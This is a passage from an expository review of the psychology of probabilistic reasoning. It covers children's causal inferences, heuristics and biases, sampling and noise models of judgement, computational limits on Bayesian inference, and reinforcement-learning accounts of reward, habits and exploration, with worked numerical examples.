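The first test rules out the last row, which raises the probability that B is a blicket from one third to 1/5 + 2/5, or 0.6. The second test rules out the third row, and the probability falls back to one third. Because A lights the machine on its own, it fully explains why the machine lit up the first time, so the first test no longer provides any evidence about B. If A had failed to light the machine on its own, B would have had to be a blicket.

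David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alison Gopnik (2004) tested these inferences in *Children's causal inferences from indirect evidence*. Children generally called B a blicket when A had failed alone and were less likely to when A had succeeded alone, although three-year-olds showed this pattern less consistently than four-year-olds. Simple theories of association cannot explain the difference, because in both cases B was on the machine once, when the machine lit up, and the later test did not involve B. More complicated theories of association can explain it, because in them a link can weaken when the expected object is absent.

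A third experiment therefore tested a prediction more specific to the Bayesian account. After A succeeds alone, the probability that B is a blicket should return to its prior. If one object in six is a blicket, the probability rises from 17% to 55% and then returns to 17%. If five in six are, it rises from 83% to 86% and then returns to 83%. Children first saw the machine respond to either a few or most of a set of objects, and then saw the same two tests of A and B. Four-year-olds were more likely to call B a blicket when blickets were common, but three-year-olds were not. The older children had apparently learned a prior during the session and used it when the other evidence was uninformative.

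Four-year-olds could produce this result without multiplying probabilities. A child could decide that B's status is unknown and then guess from how many earlier objects worked, a sensible shortcut that gives the Bayesian answer in this case. James McClelland and Richard Thompson (2007) also showed that a neural network trained on suitable earlier experience could reproduce children's causal inferences without representing causes explicitly.

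### Play after ambiguous evidence

Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz (2007) asked in *Serious fun* whether children notice when they cannot tell what causes what. Preschoolers saw a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some saw the levers pressed only together, and both toys appeared, so they could not tell which lever controlled which toy or whether one lever controlled both. Others saw what a lever did on its own. The experimenter then brought out a new box and left the child to play.

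Children usually prefer a new toy. In this experiment, those who had seen clear evidence also preferred the new toy, but those who had seen ambiguous evidence spent more of their time with the old box. A Bayesian learner would have reason to do the same, because several hypotheses remain plausible after the ambiguous evidence and pressing one lever alone would rule some of them out. After the clear evidence, another press would teach the child very little. The experiment shows that ambiguity attracts children's attention. It is weaker evidence that they design informative tests, because a child who presses levers at random will sometimes press one alone.

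### When children learn a rule that adults miss

In the calculation for A and B, one blicket is always enough to set off the machine. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues tested whether people can learn that a machine needs two. Some four- and five-year-olds and some adults first saw demonstrations in which no object worked alone but one pair worked together. Others saw demonstrations in which a single object was enough. Everyone then saw new objects. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together succeeded twice.

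If one blicket is enough to set off the machine, D's failures make it very unlikely to be a blicket, and F must have set off the machine. If the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets, and D failed earlier only because it was alone. After demonstrations of the two-blicket rule, children were more likely than adults to call D a blicket. Adults tended to keep to the usual one-blicket rule, even though it fitted the evidence less well. Children who had seen that a single object was enough called D a blicket less often, so the children were not just saying yes to every question.

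Lucas and colleagues explain the difference by the strength of the prior. Suppose the demonstrations favour the two-blicket rule over the single-blicket rule by 8 to 1. A learner who began with the two rules equally probable now gives the two-blicket rule a probability of 89%. A learner who began 95% sure of the single-blicket rule gives the two-blicket rule only 30%. Most machines that adults have encountered do respond to a single cause, so their prior is reasonable and would usually help them, but they did worse here because the experimenters had built an unusual machine.

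Alison Gopnik, a co-author of the study, has proposed that children also search more widely for explanations. The idea comes from simulated annealing, a computing method in which a program first tries many solutions, including poor ones, and gradually becomes more selective as a setting called the "temperature" is lowered. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses, with posterior probabilities of 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, the learner might try each in proportion to its probability, so the less likely one gets 10% of the attempts. At a temperature of 2, the learner uses the square roots of the probabilities instead. The odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the less likely hypothesis gets 25% of the attempts. According to this proposal, the long human childhood protects people while they explore, and adults use what they have learned.

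Gopnik and colleagues (2017) tested a wider range of ages in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search*. Preschoolers were the most likely to adopt the unusual rule for a physical machine, followed by school-age children and then adolescents and adults. When explaining someone's behaviour, preschoolers and adolescents were more likely to adopt an unusual explanation than six-year-olds or adults. A temperature that falls steadily throughout childhood does not predict the second pattern; it would have to rise again in adolescence for social questions.

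In both experiments, a wide (high-temperature) search is hard to distinguish from a weak prior, since either makes an unusual rule easier to adopt. But when the evidence clearly supports the usual rule, a learner with a weak prior should settle on it almost as firmly as anyone else, while a learner with a high temperature should keep trying unlikely alternatives and make more mistakes.

### Innate knowledge or learning

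By their first birthday, infants have watched objects fall, roll and disappear behind other things for thousands of hours. Téglás and colleagues showed that infants did not need to see how often each kind of object left the container, but the infants could have learned before the experiment that objects persist and move along continuous paths. Hierarchical learning might give infants such principles from very little experience, though Tenenbaum told MIT News that this idea was "very speculative". The difference between infants of four and a half and six months does not show whether infants learn these principles, because maturation, learning and better attention could each explain it.

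Some experiments do show learning, because the infants could not have known patterns that exist only in the laboratory, such as how often a toy would appear in Kidd's study or in which corner a shape would appear most often in Poli's. Kathryn Dewar and Fei Xu (2010) found that nine-month-olds can also learn a more general pattern. The infants watched an experimenter take objects from several boxes, and the objects from each box all had the same shape. The infants then looked longer when the experimenter took objects of two different shapes from a new box. A hierarchical Bayesian model predicts this, as it does for the bags of marbles.

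Other expectations resist new evidence. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a ball bounce in a box with three exits on one side and one on the other. The ball left through the single exit 75% of the time, and the children learned to press a button faster when it did. But when asked which side was more likely, they still chose the side with three exits. This could reflect an innate sense of possibility, but five years of experience with ordinary boxes and balls would also give a child a strong prior that a short experiment could not overcome.

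Earlier experience is much less likely to explain the results of studies with newborns. Denison and colleagues cite evidence that newborns can learn which shapes tend to follow one another. If that result is reliable, people are born able to learn from statistical patterns. It doesn't show that they are born with any particular belief about objects, samples or causes.

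## Errors in probability judgement and the limits on human computation

Eight-month-old infants seem to expect a sample to resemble the contents of the box it came from, yet adults often give badly wrong answers to short written probability problems. Psychologists have documented such errors since the 1960s, and these errors remain the main evidence that people are poor Bayesians.

### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

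Ward Edwards tested people with two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Suppose 12 chips are drawn from one bag, 8 red and 4 blue. There are four more reds than blues, so the odds for the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8. One extra red chip would justify 0.70 and two would justify 0.84, so people treated a surplus of four chips as if it were one or two.

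In the taxi problem, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people give too much weight to the evidence. In a city, 85% of the taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Blue. The witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. The probability that a taxi is Blue and the witness says so is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the probability that it is Green and the witness says Blue is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The probability that the taxi was Blue is therefore 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.17), or 0.41. Many people answer 0.80, which is the witness's accuracy. They neglect the base rate, the share of taxis that are Blue, which should serve as the prior.

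How people combine the numbers must depend on the problem, because a general habit of underweighting them cannot explain both answers. Someone who says 0.75 about the chips has turned odds of 30 to 1 into 3 to 1, roughly the cube root. If the same person discounted the witness in the same way, evidence of 4 to 1 would count as only about 1.6 to 1, and the answer would be no higher than 0.61 even if the person ignored the base rate completely.

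### The conjunction fallacy and heuristics

The conjunction fallacy, which people also commit when they judge colliding balls, became famous through a description of Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes a version without a character sketch. People estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel ended in "ing", or how many had "n" as their sixth letter. They gave higher estimates for "ing", although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

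Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people rely on heuristics, quick strategies that often work but sometimes cause systematic errors. One is to judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Another is to judge it by how easily examples come to mind, and words ending in "ing" come to mind easily. Language models make some similar errors. The heuristics approach became very influential in economics, law and medicine. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Resource-rational analysis* that it has a weakness as a theory, because researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

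### Why the same adults do well elsewhere

People are told the probabilities in the taxi problem, but they usually learn probabilities from experience. In Körding and Wolpert's reaching experiment, people had 1,000 practice trials in which to learn how the cursor shifted. Stated probabilities are easier to use when they are expressed as counts. Of 100 taxis, 15 are Blue and 85 are Green. The witness would call 12 of the Blue taxis and 17 of the Green ones Blue, so 12 of the 29 taxis that the witness calls Blue are actually Blue. But people who rely on a short run of experience may disregard a rare event, because an event with a probability of 5% fails to appear in ten observations about 60% of the time.

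Another difference is that many successful Bayesian models describe tasks in which nobody has to state a probability. People can weight sight and touch well without being able to report the weights. This distinction is imperfect, because people who played the number game or judged the towers rated probabilities explicitly, and their ratings were close to the models'. The distinction between stated and experienced probabilities also has exceptions, since the clips of colliding balls contained no numbers.

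Another explanation is that exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation, so people approximate it, and the approximation causes errors in their answers. If so, the same process could produce both the successes and the errors. Most recent theories adopt this explanation.

### Deciding from a few samples

Sampling lets people count imagined outcomes instead of doing a calculation. Someone driving to the airport, for example, might have to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver could imagine a few possible states of the traffic, with the more likely ones coming to mind more often, and take the route that is quicker in most of them. The driver does not need to represent any probabilities to do this.

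Several kinds of behaviour look like the result of very few samples. When one of two answers is correct on 70% of trials, the best strategy is to give that answer every time, but many people give it on about 70% of trials. A person who imagined one outcome per trial and answered accordingly would do the same. Someone who imagined three outcomes and gave the most common one would choose the better answer on 78% of trials, and experiments do find that people choose it more often when the rewards are larger. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, also point to people who seemed to sort objects by one or a few sampled rules. When one person makes several guesses about the same quantity, the errors resemble those of independent samples.

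Mozer and colleagues, who had explained predictions of film earnings with two remembered instances per person, thought that so few samples amounted to a different theory from the Bayesian one. Twenty per person would have satisfied them. Vul and colleagues replied by asking how many samples a person ought to draw when each one takes time. If the better option is right with probability *p*, and most of the samples favour it with probability *q*, then the person is right with probability

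*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.7, the person is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three and 70% with unlimited samples. The table averages over all values of *p* from 0.5 to 1. A right decision earns one point and a wrong one loses one. Acting takes five seconds, and each sample takes one second.

| Samples per decision | Decisions that are right | Points per decision | Points per minute |
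|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| 101 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.3 |

The first sample brings two thirds of the possible improvement, and after that a person gains more by moving on to the next decision than by sampling again. If acting takes 20 seconds instead of five, three samples are best. Vul and colleagues found that, with these rewards, one sample is best when acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Rules that let a person stop early when the first samples agree led to nearly the same numbers.

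The argument applies to frequent decisions with modest stakes. It does not justify diagnosing a patient from one imagined case, because a doctor cannot make up for a mistake with another such decision a few seconds later. The argument also holds only if the person can draw samples from the correct posterior, which may be the hardest part of a complicated problem.

### The Bayesian sampler

A few samples are enough to choose a route, but they give a poor estimate of a probability. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut, and sees it succeed, would have to conclude that success is certain. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater propose that people correct for this with a prior over probabilities. If *S* of *N* samples favour the event, the judgement is

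(*S* + *β*) ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)

This has the same effect as adding *β* imaginary samples in which the event happens and *β* in which it does not. With *β* = 1, if the event happens in the only real sample, the estimated probability is two thirds instead of 1.

On average, *S* is *N* times the true probability *p* (or, more exactly, the probability implied by the person's own beliefs). The average judgement is therefore

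[*N* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)] × *p* + *β* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*)

If *p* is 0.9, *N* is 5 and *β* is 1, this comes to (4.5 + 1) ÷ 7, or about 0.79. A true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.21, and 0.5 is unchanged. For Edwards's chips, the formula turns 0.97 into 0.73 with two samples and 0.78 with three, close to the estimates people give.

Conservatism of this kind can make judgements more accurate. If all true probabilities are equally common, an estimate from five samples is typically off by about 18 percentage points if it is the raw proportion and 15 if it is corrected. The correction helps most when the true probability is near 0.5. At a true probability of 0.9, it slightly increases the typical error, from 13 points to 15.

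Zhu and colleagues looked for independent evidence about the prior in data from an earlier study on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" appear in a large collection of British English, and what probability people say each phrase expresses. The best-fitting *β* was 0.27. With five samples, that value would only reduce 0.9 to 0.86, so strong conservatism would require either fewer samples or a stronger prior than the one fitted to these data.

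The theory explains conjunction errors by assuming that people draw fewer samples when they have to check each sample for two things. Suppose that *β* is 1, that A has a probability of 10%, and that A and B together have a probability of 8%. With ten samples for A, the average judgement is (1 + 1) ÷ 12, or 17%. With four samples for the conjunction, it is (0.32 + 1) ÷ 6, or 22%. The average judgement for the conjunction is higher because having fewer samples moves it further towards one half. If A had a probability of 60% instead, the average judgements would be 58% and 22%, and conjunction errors would be rare. People do make these errors less often when the two probabilities are far apart.

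The theory has more trouble explaining side-by-side choices like the one about Linda. A person comparing two statements could check both against the same samples, in which case they would never find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Yet the fallacy is more common in such choices than when people estimate each probability separately. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, so they have to draw new ones for the second statement, and that they draw fewer samples for a choice than for a numerical estimate.

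### Noise in memory

A rival theory needs no prior. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, but misread each case with a small probability *d*. Some of the cases in which the event happened drop out of the count and some of the others slip in, so the average estimate is

(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*

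If *d* is 1/7, a true probability of 0.9 again becomes 0.79. The two theories predict the same averages for simple events whenever *d* equals *β* ÷ (*N* + 2*β*), so researchers cannot use conservatism to tell a sensible correction from a faulty memory.

Costello and Watts used the noise model to find combinations of judgements in which the errors should cancel. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Suppose the true chances are 30% for cold, 40% for rain, 20% for both and 50% for at least one. With *d* at 0.1, the average estimates are 34%, 42%, 26% and 50%. Three of the four are wrong, but 34 + 42 − 26 − 50 is still zero. In other combinations the errors should not cancel. For example, when people judge *n* events that exclude each other, the sum of their average estimates should be (*n* − 1) × *d* higher than their average estimate of the chance that any one of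 the events happens.

People's average judgements followed both patterns. Costello and Watts argue that this is hard to explain if people use a different heuristic for each question, because nothing would make the errors match in size. The cancellation is good evidence that the same distortion affects the different questions, but it does not show what causes the distortion, since the Bayesian sampler predicts it too. Both theories also need an extra assumption (more noise or fewer samples for conjunctions) to explain why the fallacy is so common on some problems. With that assumption, the errors no longer cancel exactly.

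The theories differ over conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, a person recalls many days, picks out those that seem frosty and counts how many of them seem icy, so the person can misread a day at either step. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines frosty days directly and corrects the count once. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty days in England, and about "normal" and "typical" ones. The Bayesian sampler predicted eight departures from the rules of probability that the noise model ruled out, and seven of them appeared. It also best described the average judgements of 40 students, while the noise model best described those of 18.

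In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related kinds of weather, the Bayesian sampler fitted the average answers better for 52 of them. But when the models had to reproduce the full spread of each person's answers, and could use 24 or more samples, the noise model did better for most people. Zhu and colleagues note that a small change to how the noise model handles conditional probabilities would make its averages identical to the Bayesian sampler's. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities than about whether a prior or noise makes their estimates conservative.

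Another rival model uses the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the order of two questions can change the answers. In four experiments, Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, found that the noise model matched people's judgements better than the quantum model did. However, question order does affect people's judgements, and the Bayesian sampler cannot produce this effect if its samples are independent. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, let each sample depend on the one before, much as people listing animals tend to name similar ones together. They also extend the theory to choices, confidence and response times.

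### Making the best use of limited resources

Resource-rational analysis explains behaviour by deriving the best strategy for a mind with limited time, memory and computation. It adds these limits to Anderson's rational analysis, which assumed as few of them as possible. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for the thinking it requires. Lieder and Griffiths take the idea from artificial intelligence, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine.

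They and their colleagues have applied it to anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then gave their own estimates, which were too close to the wheel's number. The usual explanation is that people start from this anchor and adjust, but stop too soon.

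Stopping early can be sensible if adjustment takes time. Suppose a person's first guess is 8 minutes from the right answer, each adjustment halves the error, and the person loses 10 points for each minute of error that remains. The first adjustment saves 40 points, the second 20 and the third 10. If each adjustment takes time worth 15 points, the person should stop after two and accept an error of 2 minutes.

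*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and Huys, 2018) tested this by having people predict when a bus would leave. Depending on the condition, people lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither. In the first experiment, the 24 people analysed started from their own guesses. In the second, the 43 people analysed first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far their estimates moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

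| Cost of time | Cost of error | Own anchor | Given anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| None | High | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| High | None | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| High | High | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when errors were heavily penalised and less when slowness was, as the theory predicts. The percentages are harder to interpret because the actual departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster with no anchor would have seemed to stop short of them. Most theories would also predict the direction of the changes, since people lost points for being slow or inaccurate. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that, with only two levels of each penalty, they could not tell whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

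More recent evidence goes against step-by-step adjustment. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether having less time keeps estimates closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 people, and in the two studies that departed from the classic procedure to allow faster answers, anchoring itself disappeared. These results do not flatly contradict the bus experiments, where people were charged for their time rather than given less of it. But if people adjust step by step, less time should mean less adjustment in both cases.

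Critics can also object that a theorist may choose the costs to fit the behaviour, much as a Bayesian modeller may choose the prior. In the example of the 8-minute error, stopping after two adjustments is optimal if each costs between 10 and 20 points, and stopping after three if each costs between 5 and 10. Any stopping point is optimal at some cost. Lieder and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting the costs in their experiment, although they could not set the cost of mental effort.

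### Is approximate inference any easier?

Sampling theories assume that approximating a posterior takes much less computation than computing it exactly. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that this is not true in general. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false hypotheses with the highest posterior, given some observations and a network of probabilistic links. Thirty hypotheses have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion.

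The task is NP-hard, although a clever method need not try every combination. A method that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeded some fixed power of the problem's size, would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, but this assumption, that P does not equal NP, is unproved.

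On the same assumption, no fast method can always find a combination whose probability is close to the highest. Nor can any fast method always find one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that sampling has the same problem. Vul and colleagues calculated that one sample may be enough, but in a badly tangled network even one sample from the right distribution could take too long to draw.

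These results concern the hardest cases, and everyday problems may be much easier. Exact inference is fast when the network of links is close to a branching tree (it has a small "tree-width") and each variable has only a few possible values. Kwisthout and colleagues therefore ask modellers to state which restricted class of problems people face and to prove that inference is feasible within it, rather than to abandon Bayesian models. It would help sampling theories if approximation were fast for some networks where exact inference is slow, but Kwisthout (2015) described this as an open question for the search for the best explanation.

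Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag had gone further in 2010, arguing that a small tree-width is necessary for fast exact inference as well as sufficient. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so their proof no longer shows that a small tree-width is necessary. The conclusions from NP-hardness still stand because they assume only that P does not equal NP, a weaker assumption that nobody has refuted.

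### Whether people are rational

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that even a successful sampling theory could not show that people are rational. Epistemic rationality means believing what the evidence supports, and the Bayesian standard for it is exact agreement with Bayes' rule. A process that produces the conjunction fallacy fails that standard, even if it explains the fallacy well. Levy also doubts that "approximation" is the right word. A physicist who approximates an answer by simulation runs enough simulations to be confident of coming close, whereas people judging whether a tower will fall seem to run three to seven.

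Lieder and Griffiths reply, in effect, that no physical mind could meet the exact standard. Their own standard is attainable by definition, because it compares a strategy only with others that the same mind could carry out. Levy objects that this changes the question. Whether a strategy makes good use of time depends on a person's goals, so this is a question of instrumental rationality, the choice of effective means to an end. An estimate can be worth the time it took even if the evidence does not support it.

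Even by the more lenient standard, a theorist has to show that no better strategy was available. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is a problem for their own theory. If each judgement used the same number of samples, a person could keep the average judgements consistent by adding half as many imaginary cases for "A and B" as for "A". This would take no more computation than the rule people seem to follow. The researchers suggest that a single rule for every question may be more robust, because it is often unclear in real life whether a question is about one event or two. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that the benefit outweighs the inconsistency.

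The usual answer to the taxi problem, 0.80, is harder to excuse. With five samples and a *β* of 1, the Bayesian sampler would only turn the correct 0.41 into 0.44, and the exact answer takes a minute to work out with a pencil. People give the base rate more weight when the problem says that 85% of *accidents* involve Green taxis, instead of saying that 85% of taxis are Green. So they can use such a number, and their usual mistake seems to be deciding that it is irrelevant. A company's share of the taxis need not match its share of the accidents, which is a reason to doubt the base rate. But a person who had no idea which company caused more accidents would still need a prior, and 0.80 is correct only if that prior is one half.

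## Experiments on reward and choice

A diner has to eat at a new restaurant to find out how often its meals are good. Psychologists study this kind of learning with tasks in which people or animals choose repeatedly between a few options and get either a reward, such as money or juice, or nothing. Most models of these tasks come from reinforcement learning.

### Learning from prediction errors

The basic model keeps one number for each option, its value, which is an estimate of the reward to expect. After each choice, the learner updates the value of the chosen option:

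new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. Suppose a slot machine pays £1 or nothing, its value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. A win raises the value to 0.6, a second win raises it to 0.68, and a loss then lowers it to about 0.54.

The rule explains a finding called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light. The rat hears the sound before food many times, yet later behaves as if the sound predicts nothing. The light already predicted the food, so there was no error to learn from.

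This version of the rule has to wait for the reward. In temporal-difference learning, the learner also updates whenever its expectations change. The error at each moment is

error = reward + *γ* × (value of the new situation) − (value of the previous situation)

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a tone follows it, and one unit of juice follows the tone. All values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5 and *γ* is 1.

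| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and the tone gains a value of 0.5. On the second trial, the tone is therefore a pleasant surprise, which gives the light a value of 0.25. Over further trials, the error moves back to the earliest reliable signal. If the juice fails to arrive after this learning is complete, the error at the time it was expected is −1.

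### Dopamine and the error signal

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain behave much like this error. In an untrained monkey, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the animal got juice. After several days in which a light signalled the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice did not come, their firing fell below its normal rate at the time the juice was due, more than a second after the light. This drop is especially strong evidence because the only thing the neurons could be reacting to at that moment was the absence of an expected reward.

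To reproduce the timing, the model needs a separate value for each moment after the light, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain could keep such a record. The neurons also responded to new objects unrelated to reward, at least for the first few presentations.

According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a more recent theory called ANCCR instead proposes that dopamine conveys how strongly an event is associated with reward as its cause. In this theory, the animal learns by looking back from each reward to what came before it, and its memory for earlier events lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

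*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* links the speed of learning to the time between rewards. With the best-fitting settings in its ANCCR simulations, the learning rate is about 1% when rewards come a minute apart and 11% when they come ten minutes apart. The basic temporal-difference rule has a fixed learning rate, so it does not explain a difference of this size.

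Other evidence favours looking forward. Suppose a cue always precedes a reward, and an experimenter adds extra rewards, either without warning or after a second cue. An animal that looks back from rewards would find that the first cue precedes the same reduced share of them in both cases. For an animal that looks forward from cues, only the unannounced rewards make the first cue less informative, because a reward might now come without any cue. Qian and colleagues found that the unannounced rewards weakened the response to the first cue more than the announced ones did. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, in which case some cue still precedes every reward in the second condition. This is plausible, but testing it requires measuring how far the animals confuse the cues.

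### Habits and plans

A model-free learner stores only values, so it can repeat what has worked but cannot predict what each action will lead to. Researchers associate this kind of learning with habits. A model-based learner plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions.

The traditional way to distinguish planning from model-free learning is to make a reward unappealing. A rat learns to press two levers, each for pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavours away from the levers, and offers the levers again without any pellets. A planner should avoid the lever for that flavour, but a model-free learner should press both as before, because pressing them has never led to a bad result. Rats avoid the lever after brief training but may still press it after long training.

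In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates the two kinds of learning on every trial. Seventeen people made about 200 pairs of choices. They first chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one pair of options 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. People then chose from the pair they reached and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

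Suppose someone chooses A, lands in the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, since A ended in a reward. A planner reasons that this pair is worth reaching and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raises the estimated value of the pair by 10 points, it adds 3 points to A and 7 to B. The two learners respond to the last trial as follows:

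| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pair, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual pair, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare pair, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare pair, no win | Switch | Repeat |

People used both model-free learning and planning. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual pair. Fourteen of the 17 participants showed a clear effect of reward, ten showed the pattern expected from planning, and seven showed both. In a model that mixes the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for planning.

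Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains, expecting the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine, to show a purely model-free prediction error. But the signal also reflected planning, more so in people whose choices relied more on planning. This is hard to reconcile with a separate habit system that doesn't use the task's structure.

### What the two-step task measures

Planning in this task takes effort but earns no extra reward. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated both kinds of learner with their best settings. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. A simplified version with clearer differences between good and bad options raised these figures to 64.9% and 59.4%, so planning earns more reward in that version.

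Akam and colleagues also showed that a learner can produce the planner's pattern without planning. One such learner treats the result of the last trial as a signal and learns by trial and error what to do next. For example, after a win in B's usual pair, choosing B is usually rewarded. Four such associations reproduce the whole right-hand column of the table. Another learner keeps track of which pair is currently better and has a fixed response to each. These strategies are a particular concern with animals, which get thousands of trials to learn them.

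Researchers can also mistake model-based choices for partly model-free ones. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people with more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. They came to this by accident, as they explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. Rewards in an earlier experiment had negative effects that neither a model-based nor a model-free system could produce, and they concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. They therefore replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. Their simulations showed that someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner.

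The 61% is therefore a poor measure of how much of human choice is habit, because it is the best-fitting weight in a model that allows only two strategies and assumes everyone understood the task. The experiment still rules out the simplest model-free account, which cannot explain why the kind of transition mattered.

### Trying new options

A learner also has to decide when to stop using the best option it knows and try another. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* gives the example of someone new to a city who has found a favourite restaurant. Going back guarantees a good meal, but a better restaurant may be nearby.

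One solution is random exploration, which adds some chance to the choice. The crudest method that Fox et al. describe in *Exploration* is that, on a fixed share of choices, the learner picks the option that seems worse, however bad it seems. In Thompson sampling, a subtler method that uses the learner's uncertainty, the learner draws one sample from its beliefs about each option and picks the option with the higher sample. In directed exploration, the learner instead seeks out information deliberately by giving uncertain options a bonus.

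Suppose a diner's best estimate is 7 out of 10 for restaurant A and 6 for restaurant B. The table shows cases with different standard deviations for the diner's beliefs about each restaurant. Directed exploration adds a bonus of one point to a restaurant's estimate for each point of standard deviation.

| Uncertainty about A | Uncertainty about B | Choice with a bonus | Chance of B with Thompson sampling |
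|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | B | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | A | 36% |

The bonus depends on which option is more uncertain, so it cancels out in the last row. The randomness of Thompson sampling depends on the total uncertainty and is greatest in that row. On a graph of the probability of choosing B against the difference in estimated value, a bonus shifts the curve sideways and greater randomness flattens it. Samuel Gershman used this contrast in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018). Two experiments showed both effects, and a model that combined the two methods described people's choices best.

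Robert Wilson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 by changing how many choices people had left. New information is useful only if people can use it in a later choice. People picked the less familiar option more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. With six left, their choices also varied more when both options were equally familiar.

A brain-stimulation experiment supports the division between directed and random exploration. Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017), in *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front of the brain. This reduced directed exploration but not random exploration. The result is better evidence for two processes than a good fit from a combined model, which might fit well just because it is more flexible.

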